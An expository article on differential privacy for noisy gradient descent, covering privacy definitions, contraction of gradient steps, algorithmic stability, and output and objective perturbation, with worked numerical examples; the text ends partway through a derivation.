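# Differential privacy of noisy gradient descent from the contraction of its updates

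## Noisy gradient descent and what differential privacy asks of it

Noisy gradient descent is a method for training machine-learning models on sensitive data. Like ordinary gradient descent, it improves a model in many small steps, but it adds random noise to each step. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output may depend on any one person's record. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted differential privacy, as Dong, Roth and Su note in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). Older ways of anonymising data had failed publicly when a newspaper identified people in released AOL search logs and two researchers did the same with Netflix data.

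In March 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, finalised its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge the privacy promises software vendors make. The privacy libraries for TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all include noisy gradient descent, according to *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022).

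### How a model can give away a record

A trained model can leak its training records even though nobody deliberately stores them in it. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who has the finished model and knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. This attacker can recover the missing record exactly from linear, ridge and logistic regression models solved to the exact optimum.

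In logistic regression, an attacker who knows all the records but one can recover the missing record from the trained model. Each record has a loss, which measures how badly the model fits that record. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At the optimum, the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the known records' gradients, which the attacker can compute. If the model has an intercept, each gradient is the record's list of features, with a 1 appended, multiplied by the model's prediction error on that record. The last coordinate of the gradient is the error. Dividing the gradient by the error gives the features, and the sign of the error gives the label.

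Algebra like this does not work on neural networks, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to guess the missing record from a model's weights. It produced recognisable training images from a small image classifier. Language models have a related weakness in that they tend to memorise training text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes attackers who have a model generate a large amount of text and then test which passages came from its training data.

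That last test is membership inference, which tries to decide whether a particular record was in the training set. Even this single bit of information can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients tested for some disease, membership alone reveals that a person took the test.

A training algorithm without randomness cannot prevent membership inference by the informed attacker. If the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates, they can train a model with each and check which one matches the published model. Protection therefore requires randomness in training, and the randomness has to stay secret. If the developer publishes the random seed with the code, the attacker can reproduce the noise.

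The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows all the records but one. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones. The definition compares *neighbouring datasets*, which are two datasets of the same size that differ in one record. Researchers call this replace adjacency. Some papers instead use remove adjacency, where one dataset is the other plus an extra record, and constants can differ between the two definitions.

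### The update, term by term

Let the dataset hold n records, and let fᵢ(w) be the loss of model w on record i. One step of noisy gradient descent computes

w_{k+1} = Π[ w_k − η( g_k(w_k) + Z_{k+1} ) ].

- w_k is the model after k steps, a vector of d numbers. The starting point w₀ does not depend on the data.
- g_k(w_k) is the average of the gradients ∇fᵢ(w_k) over a batch of b records.
- Z_{k+1} is fresh Gaussian noise, independent of everything before it, with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates.
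- η is the step size, also known as the learning rate.
- Π is an optional projection. If the update lands outside a permitted convex set of models, Π moves it to the nearest point of that set.

The batch can take several forms. With full batches, b = n and every step uses every record. With random batches, each step draws b records at random, so a given record takes part with probability b/n. With cyclic batches, the program splits the dataset into n/b fixed groups and works through them in order, so each record takes part once per pass. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024) reports that standard software often does something similar but shuffles the order on each pass.

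How much can one record change one step? Suppose no record's gradient is longer than L. Replacing a record then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2L, since the old and the new gradient could point in opposite directions. With full batches the average changes by at most 2L/n and the updated model by at most

s = 2ηL/n.

The *step gap* is the largest distance between the updates that two neighbouring datasets produce from the same point. With smaller batches of size b, the gap is 2ηL/b on steps that use the record where the datasets differ, and zero on the others. Reducing the batch size means that fewer steps use this record, but it has more weight in each step that does.

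In the update above, the noise that reaches the model has standard deviation ησ, because the step size η multiplies the noise along with the gradient. Altschuler and Talwar point out that other papers write this quantity as σ√η or simply σ. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) uses two conventions, writing the total noise as σ in its opening theorem and as ησ in its algorithm. If η = 0.1 and the noise reaching the model has standard deviation 0.002, then σ is 0.02 under the ησ convention, 0.0063 under σ√η and 0.002 under σ. From here on, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the gradient, and ησ is the standard deviation of the noise on the model.

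The letter L can also cause confusion. Bok and colleagues use it for the largest difference between two gradients. If L instead bounds the length of each gradient, that difference can be as large as 2L.

### Definitions of privacy

Write A(S) for the random output of an algorithm A on dataset S. The algorithm is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E,

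Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The event could be anything an attacker might look for, such as "the third weight is above 2". For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets the probability of any event grow by about 10% when one record changes. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The definition assumes nothing about what the attacker already knows.

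The term δ allows for rare failures, and *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains why it has to be small. The definition treats a mild weakening of the guarantee with probability δ the same as the full exposure of a secret with that probability. An algorithm that publishes one of the n records at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it always exposes somebody. The usual advice is therefore to choose δ far below 1/n.

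Proofs often use a different measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1 between distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_{x∼Q}[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ].

It is zero when P and Q are equal. A larger α gives more weight to the outcomes where P is much more likely than Q. An algorithm is (α, ρ)-*Rényi differentially private* if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ρ. Mironov proved that such an algorithm is also (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ between 0 and 1, with

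ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Another definition considers an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether it came from S or S′. Any test the attacker uses can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and lowering the rate of one tends to raise the other. Dong and colleagues define privacy by this whole trade-off. An algorithm is f-differentially private if no test with false-alarm rate p can have a miss rate below f(p).

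They give special attention to the trade-off between two bell curves. An algorithm is *μ-Gaussian private* if telling S from S′ is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). The best test for the bell curves sets a threshold and decides for N(μ, 1) above it. A false-alarm rate of p puts the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The miss rate is then

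G_μ(p) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − μ ).

A single number μ thus fixes the whole curve. It also fixes ε for every δ, through an exact formula:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The middle column of the table gives the error rate of the best test that makes both kinds of error equally often, so 50% would be pure guessing.

| μ | Error rate of the balanced test | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.34 |
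| 0.5 | 40% | 1.99 |
| 1 | 31% | 4.38 |
| 3 | 7% | 16.7 |

Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically no privacy. At μ = 6 both error rates can fall to about one in a thousand.

### Gaussian noise and post-processing

The theory relies mainly on two facts about Gaussians. If two Gaussian distributions have the same standard deviation τ in every coordinate and their centres are a distance a apart, their Rényi divergence of order α is αa²/(2τ²), and telling them apart is exactly as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with μ = a/τ.

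Both facts can be proved in one dimension, whatever d is, because the two distributions differ only along the line through their centres. For the first, the expectation in the Rényi divergence is the integral of P^α·Q^(1−α). Completing the square in the exponent shows that it equals exp(α(α − 1)a²/(2τ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives αa²/(2τ²). For the second, dividing by τ turns the two distributions into bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres a/τ apart.

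With μ = a/τ, the first fact gives αμ²/2, and every μ-Gaussian private algorithm satisfies this Rényi bound at all orders. However, converting Rényi bounds to ε gives a larger value than necessary. For the same algorithm with μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Mironov's conversion gives ε = 0.48 at the best order, α ≈ 49, whereas the exact formula gives 0.34.

Under all of these definitions, processing the output without going back to the data cannot weaken the guarantee. This is the *post-processing* rule. It holds because an attacker who can run a test on the processed output could also process the original output and run the same test. Rounding the weights of a private model or training it further on public data therefore preserves the guarantee. The projection Π post-processes the noisy step before it, so it never adds to that step's privacy loss.

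### A running example

To make the later bounds easier to compare, we use an example with full batches, n = 1000 records, L = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 0.02. The step gap is s = 2 × 0.1 × 1/1000 = 0.0002. Each step adds noise to the model with standard deviation ησ = 0.002 per coordinate, ten times the step gap.

If one step is run from the same model on two neighbouring datasets, the results before projection are two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.002 and centres at most 0.0002 apart. One step is therefore 0.1-Gaussian private, and its Rényi divergence of order α is at most 0.005α. An attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect the difference at most about 6.1% of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing. The step size η cancels out, since μ = s/(ησ) = 2L/(nσ), so the privacy of a single step depends only on the gradient bound L, the dataset size n and σ.

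Three properties of the loss and the domain come into play once there are many steps:

- *Smoothness*, M = 1: the loss curves upwards or downwards by at most M in any direction, so its gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two models.
- *Strong convexity*, m = 0.1, in some versions of the example: the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction.
- *Domain diameter*, D = 1 or D = 0.01, in other versions: the projection keeps all models in a convex set in which no two points are further apart than D. These diameters equal 5,000 and 50 step gaps.

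The strong convexity comes from a regulariser, a penalty such as (m/2)‖w‖² that the developer adds to the loss to keep the weights small. The bound L = 1 has to hold only for the part of the loss that depends on the record. The penalty's gradient, mw, grows without limit as the weights grow, but the penalty is the same for both datasets, so it cancels in the difference between their updates and the step gap remains 0.0002.

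### Releasing every model, or only the last

Training takes many steps, and the privacy of the whole run depends on what the developer releases. In federated learning, where many devices train a model together and exchange updates as they go, an attacker can sometimes see the full sequence w₁, w₂, …, w_T. A developer can also keep every intermediate model secret and publish only w_T, as a hospital might after training on its own servers. Recent work such as *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025), on training that estimates gradients from loss values alone, calls the first setting public-state and the second hidden-state.

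A privacy guarantee for the full sequence of models also covers the last model alone, because discarding the others is post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee. The standard analysis, composition, relies on this. It adds up the privacy loss from every step as if the developer had published every model, and the total grows without limit as training goes on. Feldman and colleagues observed in 2018 that all existing proofs of the sharper composition theorems assumed that every model was released, whether or not the algorithm required it.

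Does the privacy loss of the last model really keep growing with the number of steps? The answer matters in practice because models often improve with longer training, but a developer with a fixed privacy budget must stop training when the bound reaches it or add more noise from the start.

The question was still open in 2022, even for smooth convex losses on a bounded domain, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. With full batches, every step uses the sensitive record again, and Altschuler and Talwar noted that, as far as anyone knew, noisy training might run for a long time while memorising its data. But every step also adds fresh noise to whatever earlier steps picked up.

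Direct calculation generally works only for the first step. After that step the model has a Gaussian distribution, apart from the projection, and the formulas above apply. In the second step the noise from the first passes through the gradient, which is usually a nonlinear function of the model, and from then on there is generally no formula for the distribution. We can still bound how far apart a noiseless gradient step can push two models that already differ.

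## When a gradient step does not push two models apart

Suppose that two models v and w take one noiseless gradient step on the same data. The *gradient map* φ(w) = w − ηg(w) sends each model to its next position, where g is the gradient of the average loss F over the batch. The *Lipschitz constant* c of this map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two models, so that

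‖φ(v) − φ(w)‖ ≤ c · ‖v − w‖ for all v and w.

The map is *nonexpansive* if c ≤ 1, *strictly contractive* if c < 1 and *expansive* if c > 1. Feldman et al. and Bok et al. instead call any map with c ≤ 1 contractive, including the map that leaves every model unchanged.

### Smooth convex losses

For a model with a single weight and a bowl-shaped loss, the slope of the loss rises from left to right. A gradient step therefore moves the right-hand of two such models further left than the other, so they move toward each other. They end up further apart only if the step is so long that they pass each other and overshoot by more than their original distance. If the curvature is at most M, a step size of 2/M or less never leaves them further apart.

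To prove this for any number of weights, write Δ = v − w for the difference between the models and r = g(v) − g(w) for the difference between their gradients. Expanding the square gives

‖φ(v) − φ(w)‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2η⟨r, Δ⟩ + η²‖r‖²,

where ⟨r, Δ⟩ is the inner product. Convex M-smooth losses satisfy an inequality known as cocoercivity, ⟨r, Δ⟩ ≥ ‖r‖²/M. Substituting it gives

‖φ(v) − φ(w)‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − η(2/M − η)‖r‖².

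The last term only reduces the distance as long as η ≤ 2/M, so the map is nonexpansive.

Cocoercivity itself takes a few lines. The function H(u) = F(u) − ⟨g(w), u⟩ is convex and its gradient vanishes at w, so w minimises it. At v its gradient is r. Because H curves upwards by at most M, moving from v to v − r/M lowers it by at least ‖r‖²/(2M), and the minimum H(w) must lie at least that far below H(v). In terms of F,

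F(v) − F(w) − ⟨g(w), v − w⟩ ≥ ‖r‖²/(2M).

The same inequality holds with v and w exchanged, and adding the two gives cocoercivity.

The limit on the step size is sharp. For F(w) = w²/2, which has M = 1, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − η. At η = 2 each step takes w to −w, so the distance between two models stays the same. At η = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, and the distance grows by half at every step.

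Smoothness matters as well. The absolute value |w| is convex, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so no finite M exists. With η = 0.1, a step takes the model 0.01 to −0.09 and the model −0.01 to 0.09. Their distance grows ninefold, from 0.02 to 0.18, and this factor increases without limit as the two models start closer together on opposite sides of zero. The hinge loss of support vector machines has a similar kink. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) replaces the hinge loss with a smooth approximation, the Huber loss.

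### The constant for strongly convex and non-convex losses

When the loss has second derivatives, one calculation gives c for every kind of smooth loss. The gradient difference is then r = AΔ, where the matrix A is the average of the second-derivative matrices along the line from w to v. It follows that

φ(v) − φ(w) = (I − ηA)Δ.

The eigenvalues of A are curvatures of the loss. For an m-strongly convex loss they lie between m and M, so the step multiplies each component of Δ by some 1 − ηλ with λ in that range. The extreme values occur at the ends, which gives

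c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|).

The constant c is below 1 for every step size between 0 and 2/M. *RandProx* (2022) proves the same formula without second derivatives, by applying cocoercivity to the loss minus (m/2)‖w‖². In the running example, with η = 0.1, m = 0.1 and M = 1, c = 0.99.

The quadratic F(w) = (m·w₁² + M·w₂²)/2, with two weights, shows that no smaller constant is possible. In the running example, a step multiplies the first weight by 0.99 and the second by 0.9, so two models that differ only in the first weight get 1% closer per step. The flattest direction therefore limits the contraction. Increasing the step size η lowers c until η = 2/(M + m), about 1.82 here, where each step multiplies the distance between the models by 0.82 in both directions. Beyond that point, overshooting in the steep direction makes c rise again.

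The quadratic is also useful for checking published constants. Wu and colleagues state c = 1 − 2ηMm/(M + m), which is 0.982 in the running example. This is too small, because the quadratic attains 0.99. Their expression is a valid factor for the squared distance, so the factor for the distance itself should be its square root. The error does not affect their privacy proofs, which use 1 − ηm instead.

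For smooth losses that need not be convex, the curvatures lie between −M and M, and the same calculation gives

c = 1 + ηM.

The function F(w) = cos w has a ridge at w = 0, where its curvature is −1, and valleys at π and −π. With η = 0.1, two models at 0.01 and −0.01 move down opposite sides of the ridge, and the distance between them grows by 10% in the first step, as c = 1.1 allows.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed that adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on large weights to such a loss lowers the constant to 1 + η(M − μ). With η = 0.1, M = 1 and μ = 0.1, the constant falls only from 1.1 to 1.09. The map becomes contractive only when μ is larger than M, the curvature of the original loss.

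### Projection onto a convex set

If an update ends with a projection Π onto a closed convex set, the constant c still holds, because the projection is itself nonexpansive. Let p and q be the points of the set nearest to u and v. Since the set is convex, it contains the whole line from p to q, and moving from p towards q cannot bring us closer to u. The angle at p between the directions to u and to q is therefore at least 90 degrees, which means that ⟨u − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0. Likewise, ⟨v − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

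‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩ ≤ ‖u − v‖ · ‖p − q‖,

and dividing by ‖p − q‖ gives ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖.

Projecting two models onto a set is guaranteed not to push them apart only if the set is convex. Rescaling every model to length exactly 1 projects it onto a sphere, which is not convex. Two models 0.01 either side of the centre would land on opposite sides of the sphere, and the distance between them would grow from 0.02 to 2. Scaling back only the models longer than 1 projects onto a ball, which is convex, so it does not push models apart.

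### Two runs on neighbouring datasets

So far both models have used the same data. Now let one run use dataset S, with gradient map φ, and the other a neighbouring dataset S′, with map φ′. Both start from the same model and add no noise. After t steps they have reached w_t and w′_t, and gap(t) is the distance between them. Their next difference splits into two parts:

φ(w_t) − φ′(w′_t) = [φ(w_t) − φ(w′_t)] + [φ(w′_t) − φ′(w′_t)].

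The first bracket compares two models under the same map and is at most c·gap(t) long. The second compares two datasets at the same model, and its length is at most the step gap s. Together they give the recursion

gap(t+1) ≤ c · gap(t) + s.

With gap(0) = 0, the bound after T steps is s(1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)). This equals sT when c = 1, and s(1 − c^T)/(1 − c) otherwise. In the running example, where s = 0.0002, the bound takes the following values.

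| Loss | c | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.99 | at most 0.013 | at most 0.02 |
| Convex | 1 | at most 0.02 | at most 2.0 |
| Non-convex | 1.1 | at most 27.6 | no useful bound |

For strongly convex losses, the gap between the two models never exceeds s/(1 − c), however long training lasts. When c = 1 − ηm, this bound is 2L/(mn), which doesn't depend on the step size η. A smaller step reduces how much the differing record can add to the gap each time, but it also shrinks the existing gap more slowly.

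Linear losses attain the values for c = 1. If the differing record has loss w in one dataset and −w in the other, and all other losses are linear, the runs drift apart by exactly 0.0002 per step and are 2.0 apart after 10,000 steps. If the penalty 0.05w² is added, the distance between the runs instead approaches the ceiling of 0.02, which is also the distance between the two exact minimisers.

For non-convex losses, the recursion can greatly overestimate the distance between the two models. Suppose that 999 records have the loss cos w, that the last record has loss w in one dataset and −w in the other, and that training starts at w = 0, on the ridge between two valleys. The last record then determines which valley the model falls into. Computed directly, the two models are 5.8 apart after 100 steps and settle about 2π ≈ 6.3 apart. The recursion gives a bound of 27.6 because it applies the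 ridge's separation rate at every step, even after the models have left the ridge.

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) tightens the recursion. Each model moves at most ηL in a step, so the gap can grow by at most 2ηL. Taking the smaller of the two bounds at each step reduces 27.6 to about 7.5. On a bounded domain, the gap also cannot exceed the domain's diameter.

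When the loss is convex but not smooth, there is no c to put into the recursion, but convexity still limits the damage. The inner product ⟨r, Δ⟩ cannot be negative, so when both models use the same data, the squared distance grows by at most (2ηL)² per step. From this, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, derived the full-batch bound

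gap(T) ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

In the running example this gives 24 after 10,000 steps, compared with 2.0 for smooth losses. The √T term is unavoidable in general. Bassily and colleagues constructed a loss, the maximum of several linear functions, for which one record causes a sequence of steps, each at right angles to the model's current position. Their example needs a model with at least min(T, 1/η²) weights, which is 100 here.

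If both runs add the same noise, it cancels when we subtract one model from the other, so the recursion does not change. The recursion also works with small batches. A step that does not use the differing record multiplies the gap by at most c, and a step that uses it adds at most 2ηL/b. However, the loss on every batch must then have the required curvature, whereas full-batch training requires this only of the average loss over all records.

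### Stability and generalisation

Hardt and colleagues used this recursion to study why models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses one record or a small batch at each step, perform almost as well on new data as on their training data. The *generalisation error* is the difference between the average loss on new records and the average loss on the training records.

Their argument relies on *uniform stability*, a notion from earlier work by Bousquet and Elisseeff. A training algorithm A is β-uniformly stable if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every record z,

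E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ β,

where f(w; z) is the loss of model w on record z and the average runs over the algorithm's own random choices. The expected generalisation error is then at most β. To see why, draw a training set and one fresh record from the same population, and swap the fresh record for a training record. The result is a neighbouring dataset, and since all records come from the same population, the swap turns a question about unseen data into one about neighbouring datasets.

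If no gradient is longer than L, the losses of two models differ by at most L times the distance between them, so it is enough to bound the average gap. When each step uses one randomly chosen record, the algorithm picks the differing record with probability 1/n. For smooth convex losses, the gap grows by at most 2ηL if the algorithm picks that record and does not grow if it picks any other. The average gap therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step, which is the full-batch step gap s. After T steps, the algorithm is uniformly stable with β = 2ηL²T/n. For strongly convex losses, it is uniformly stable with β = 2L²/(mn), regardless of the number of steps.

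Non-convex losses need a different argument, because the gap between the two models can grow exponentially once it appears. Hardt and colleagues observed that it usually takes a while to appear. The chance that training uses the differing record within its first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and if the step size shrinks in the meantime, later steps separate the models less. For losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most a/t, they obtained a stability bound that grows like T^q/n, with q = aM/(aM + 1). Full-batch training has no such delay, because it uses every record from the first step. It can fail to be stable on a double well, as in the example with the 999 cosines.

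Experiments also measured the gap in image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and in a language model. Each network was trained twice with the same random seed, with one random training example replaced in one of the runs, and the final weights were compared. The distance between the two runs grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It grew much faster when the altered example was used in the first step, which supports the burn-in explanation. The experiments tested only random substitutions, so they cannot rule out a much larger gap for some unusual record.

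The original analysis left open what happens with momentum, where each update carries over part of the previous one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses this case and, as its title indicates, finds that the method is stable.

### Why privacy needs the worst case

A small average gap is enough for generalisation but not for differential privacy. Suppose a single step of the running example uses one randomly chosen record instead of the full batch. With probability 999/1000 the record is the same in both runs, and the gap is zero. With probability 1/1000 it is the record that differs, and the gap can be 2ηL = 0.2. The average gap is then 0.0002, the same as for a full-batch step.

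Suppose the developer relies on this average and adds noise with standard deviation 0.002, as in the full-batch example. When the step uses the differing record, the two possible outputs lie 100 standard deviations apart. If no other record has a similar gradient, an attacker can tell them apart almost with certainty. The step uses the differing record in one run in a thousand, so δ cannot be much below 1/n, which is the failure rate of an algorithm that publishes one record at random.

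Wu and colleagues describe the stability in Hardt and colleagues' analysis as average-case and differential privacy as worst-case. They therefore compare the two runs under the same random choices and bound the gap for every sequence of choices. If the choices do not depend on the data, each sequence has the same probability under both datasets. Noise that hides the gap for every sequence then gives the same privacy guarantee when the sequence is chosen at random. A bound that holds with very high probability also works if the developer adds the probability of failure to δ.

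The worst-case gap between the two models now depends heavily on how the batches are drawn. If each step draws its record independently, the differing record could be drawn every time, and for convex losses the gap can reach 2ηLT, which is n times the average bound. If training instead makes k passes through the data in shuffled order, each pass uses the differing record exactly once, so the gap is at most 2ηLk/b with batches of size b, whatever the order.

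Even with strong convexity, the worst-case gap can be much larger than the average. In the running example with single-record batches, the average gap is at most 0.02, but the gap can be about 0.2 if the differing record comes last, because no later step contracts its effect. Wu and colleagues showed that a step size of 1/(mt), capped at 1/M, limits the worst-case gap to 2L/(mn), which is 0.02 in the example. Late steps are small, and the effects of early steps have more time to fade. With such a worst-case bound, a developer can train without noise and add noise once, to the finished model.

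## Adding noise once instead of at every step

*Output perturbation* is the simplest private training method based on the gap between two runs. The developer trains without noise, computes an upper bound Δ on how far replacing one record could move the final model, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each weight. Like a single noisy step, releasing this model is μ-Gaussian private, here with μ = Δ/τ.

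The table shows how much noise the running example needs for μ = 0.5.

| Steps | Gap, c = 0.99 | Noise per weight | Gap, c = 1 | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With strong convexity, noise of 0.04 is enough however long the developer trains, but without it the noise has to grow with every step. Taking smaller steps does not reduce the noise needed if training then takes proportionally more of them, because the gap 2ηLT/n depends on the product ηT. On a domain of diameter 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, but the noise would still have to be 2 per weight, twice the domain's diameter.

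### Bolt-on private gradient descent

Older versions of output perturbation often assumed the developer had found the exact minimiser of the loss, which real optimisers only approach. Wu and colleagues instead bounded the gap between the models that training produces after k passes through shuffled data. They call the method "bolt-on" because it adds noise to the output of existing training code without changing the code.

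For convex losses, a constant step size and single-record batches, Wu and colleagues bound the gap by 2ηLk, which in the running example is 0.2 after one pass and 4 after twenty. They also analysed shrinking step sizes, such as 2/(M(t + √n)) at step t. With these, most of the gap arises in the first pass, and the gap after twenty passes is at most about 0.14.

They also state that using batches of size b divides all of their bounds by b. This is correct for convex losses with a constant step size, but not for the bound of 2L/(mn) for strongly convex losses, where the step size is 1/(mt). After T steps, the effect of each use of the differing record has shrunk to 2L/(mbT). Since k passes take T = kn/b steps and use the record k times, the bound on the total effect is 2L/(mn) for any b.

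A simple example confirms this. Suppose record i has the loss −⟨xᵢ, w⟩ + (m/2)‖w‖², where xᵢ has length at most L. With step size 1/(mt) at step t, the model after each full pass is 1/m times the average of the xᵢ. Replacing a record x of length L by −x therefore moves the model by 2L/(mn), whatever the batch size. Wu and colleagues used batches of 50 in their main strongly convex experiments, so they added 50 times less noise than their proof supports.

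The experiments compared bolt-on training with two algorithms that add noise at every step, one by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) and one by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014). All three ran in Bismarck, a system for training models inside a database. Implementing the bolt-on method took about ten lines of Python, while the other two needed dozens of lines of C. The other two were two to three times slower with batches of 10 and up to six times slower with single-record batches. With batches of 500, the difference in speed practically disappeared.

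Wu and colleagues trained logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST), protein data and forest cover data. Their method was more accurate than both alternatives in every test, by a factor of up to four. Because of the batch-size error, only the tests without strong convexity compare the methods fairly at the stated privacy level. Both alternatives also used older composition theorems, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

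When the loss is only convex, extra passes over the data can lower accuracy. On MNIST, with single-record batches and ε = 4, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after twenty. The ten digit classifiers shared the privacy budget, which left each with ε = 0.4. By the paper's formulas, the noise vector added to each classifier had an average length of about 1 after one pass and 20 after twenty. With twenty passes, using batches of 10 reduced that length to about 2 and brought accuracy back to 71%. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training records, the noise was negligible and accuracy almost matched that of training without privacy.

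Since the strongly convex bound does not depend on the number of passes, they suggest stopping when the training error levels off. But the bound may not apply then, because it compares only models that have taken the same number of steps. The training error depends on the data, so runs on two neighbouring datasets could stop after different numbers of passes. Fixing the number of passes in advance avoids this problem.

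### Later work on output perturbation

Chen, Lee and Kifer (2019), in *Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, derived a bound for strongly convex losses with a constant step size that handles batches correctly:

Δ ≤ 2ηL / ( b(1 − c^(n/b)) ).

The exponent n/b is the number of batches in a pass. In the running example with c = 0.99, the bound is 0.2 for single-record batches, 0.032 for batches of 10, 0.022 for batches of 50 and 0.02 for full batches. Larger batches therefore lower the bound, but by less as they grow. For full batches, an earlier analysis gave 5L(M + m)/(nmM), which is 0.055 in this example.

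Chen and colleagues also used the random order of the batches to reduce the noise. Privacy is weakest when the differing record is in the last batch. If the developer shuffles the data and keeps the order secret, this record is equally likely to fall in any batch, and the privacy bound can average over its positions. This average is over exponentials of the squared gap, so late positions still contribute most. In the running example with single-record batches and final noise of 0.4, averaging lowers the Rényi bound at order 10 from 1.25 to about 0.67. Chen and colleagues also average the model periodically during training, which reduces the gap further and dampens oscillation near the minimum.

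Other papers obtain the bound in different ways. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives it from uniform stability, using strong convexity to convert a limit on the change in loss into a limit on the change in weights. *Duet* (2019) presents a programming language whose type checker can derive the bound automatically for convex losses. Output perturbation is still in use, for example in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026), which applies it to regularised regression with a cap on the slope of each record's loss.

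### Putting the noise in the objective

Output perturbation adds the same amount of noise in every direction, including those in which the loss rises steeply. *Objective perturbation*, which Chaudhuri and Monteleoni introduced in 2008, avoids this. The developer draws one random vector z before training, adds the linear term ⟨z, w⟩ to the average loss F, and publishes the minimiser of the sum. The added term moves the minimiser a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but only a little where it is steep.

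The original privacy proof holds only for the exact minimiser. Later methods allowed an approximate one but added a second dose of noise to cover the error. In October 2026, Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, proved a guarantee that needs neither an exact minimiser nor extra noise. Their algorithm draws z from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ per coordinate, starts at w₀ = 0 and repeats

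w_{k+1} = w_k − η( ∇F(w_k) + z )

for N steps with the same z. It then releases w_N.

The proof makes strong assumptions about the loss. The model must be a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, in which each record's loss depends on the weights only through the inner product ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ with its features xᵢ. The features must have bounded length, and the objective must include the penalty (m/2)‖w‖². Each record's loss must be convex, with bounds on its slope, its curvature and how fast its curvature changes. The proof also assumes that training uses full batches, a step size of at most 1/M and no projection.

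### From the published model back to the noise

The argument is simplest for the exact minimiser y, where the gradient of the tilted objective is zero and so z = −∇F(y). Anyone who knows the dataset can therefore compute the noise from the published model. An attacker deciding between neighbouring datasets S and S′ can compute the noise each would require, z = −∇F(y) and z′ = −∇F′(y), and judge which is more plausible.

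The change-of-variables formula makes this precise. If the dataset is S, the density of y is p(z)/|det J|, where p is the Gaussian density of the noise and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model with respect to z. The determinant measures how much the map from noise to model stretches volume, and stretching lowers the density. The log ratio of the densities of y under the two datasets is therefore

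ln( p(z)/p(z′) ) + ln( |det J′| / |det J| ).

*The Gaussian ratio.* The two candidates differ by g = z′ − z = ∇F(y) − ∇F′(y), which is at most G = 2L/n long. Expanding the squares in the Gaussian density gives

ln( p(z)/p(z′) ) = ⟨z, g⟩/σ² + ‖g‖²/(2σ²).

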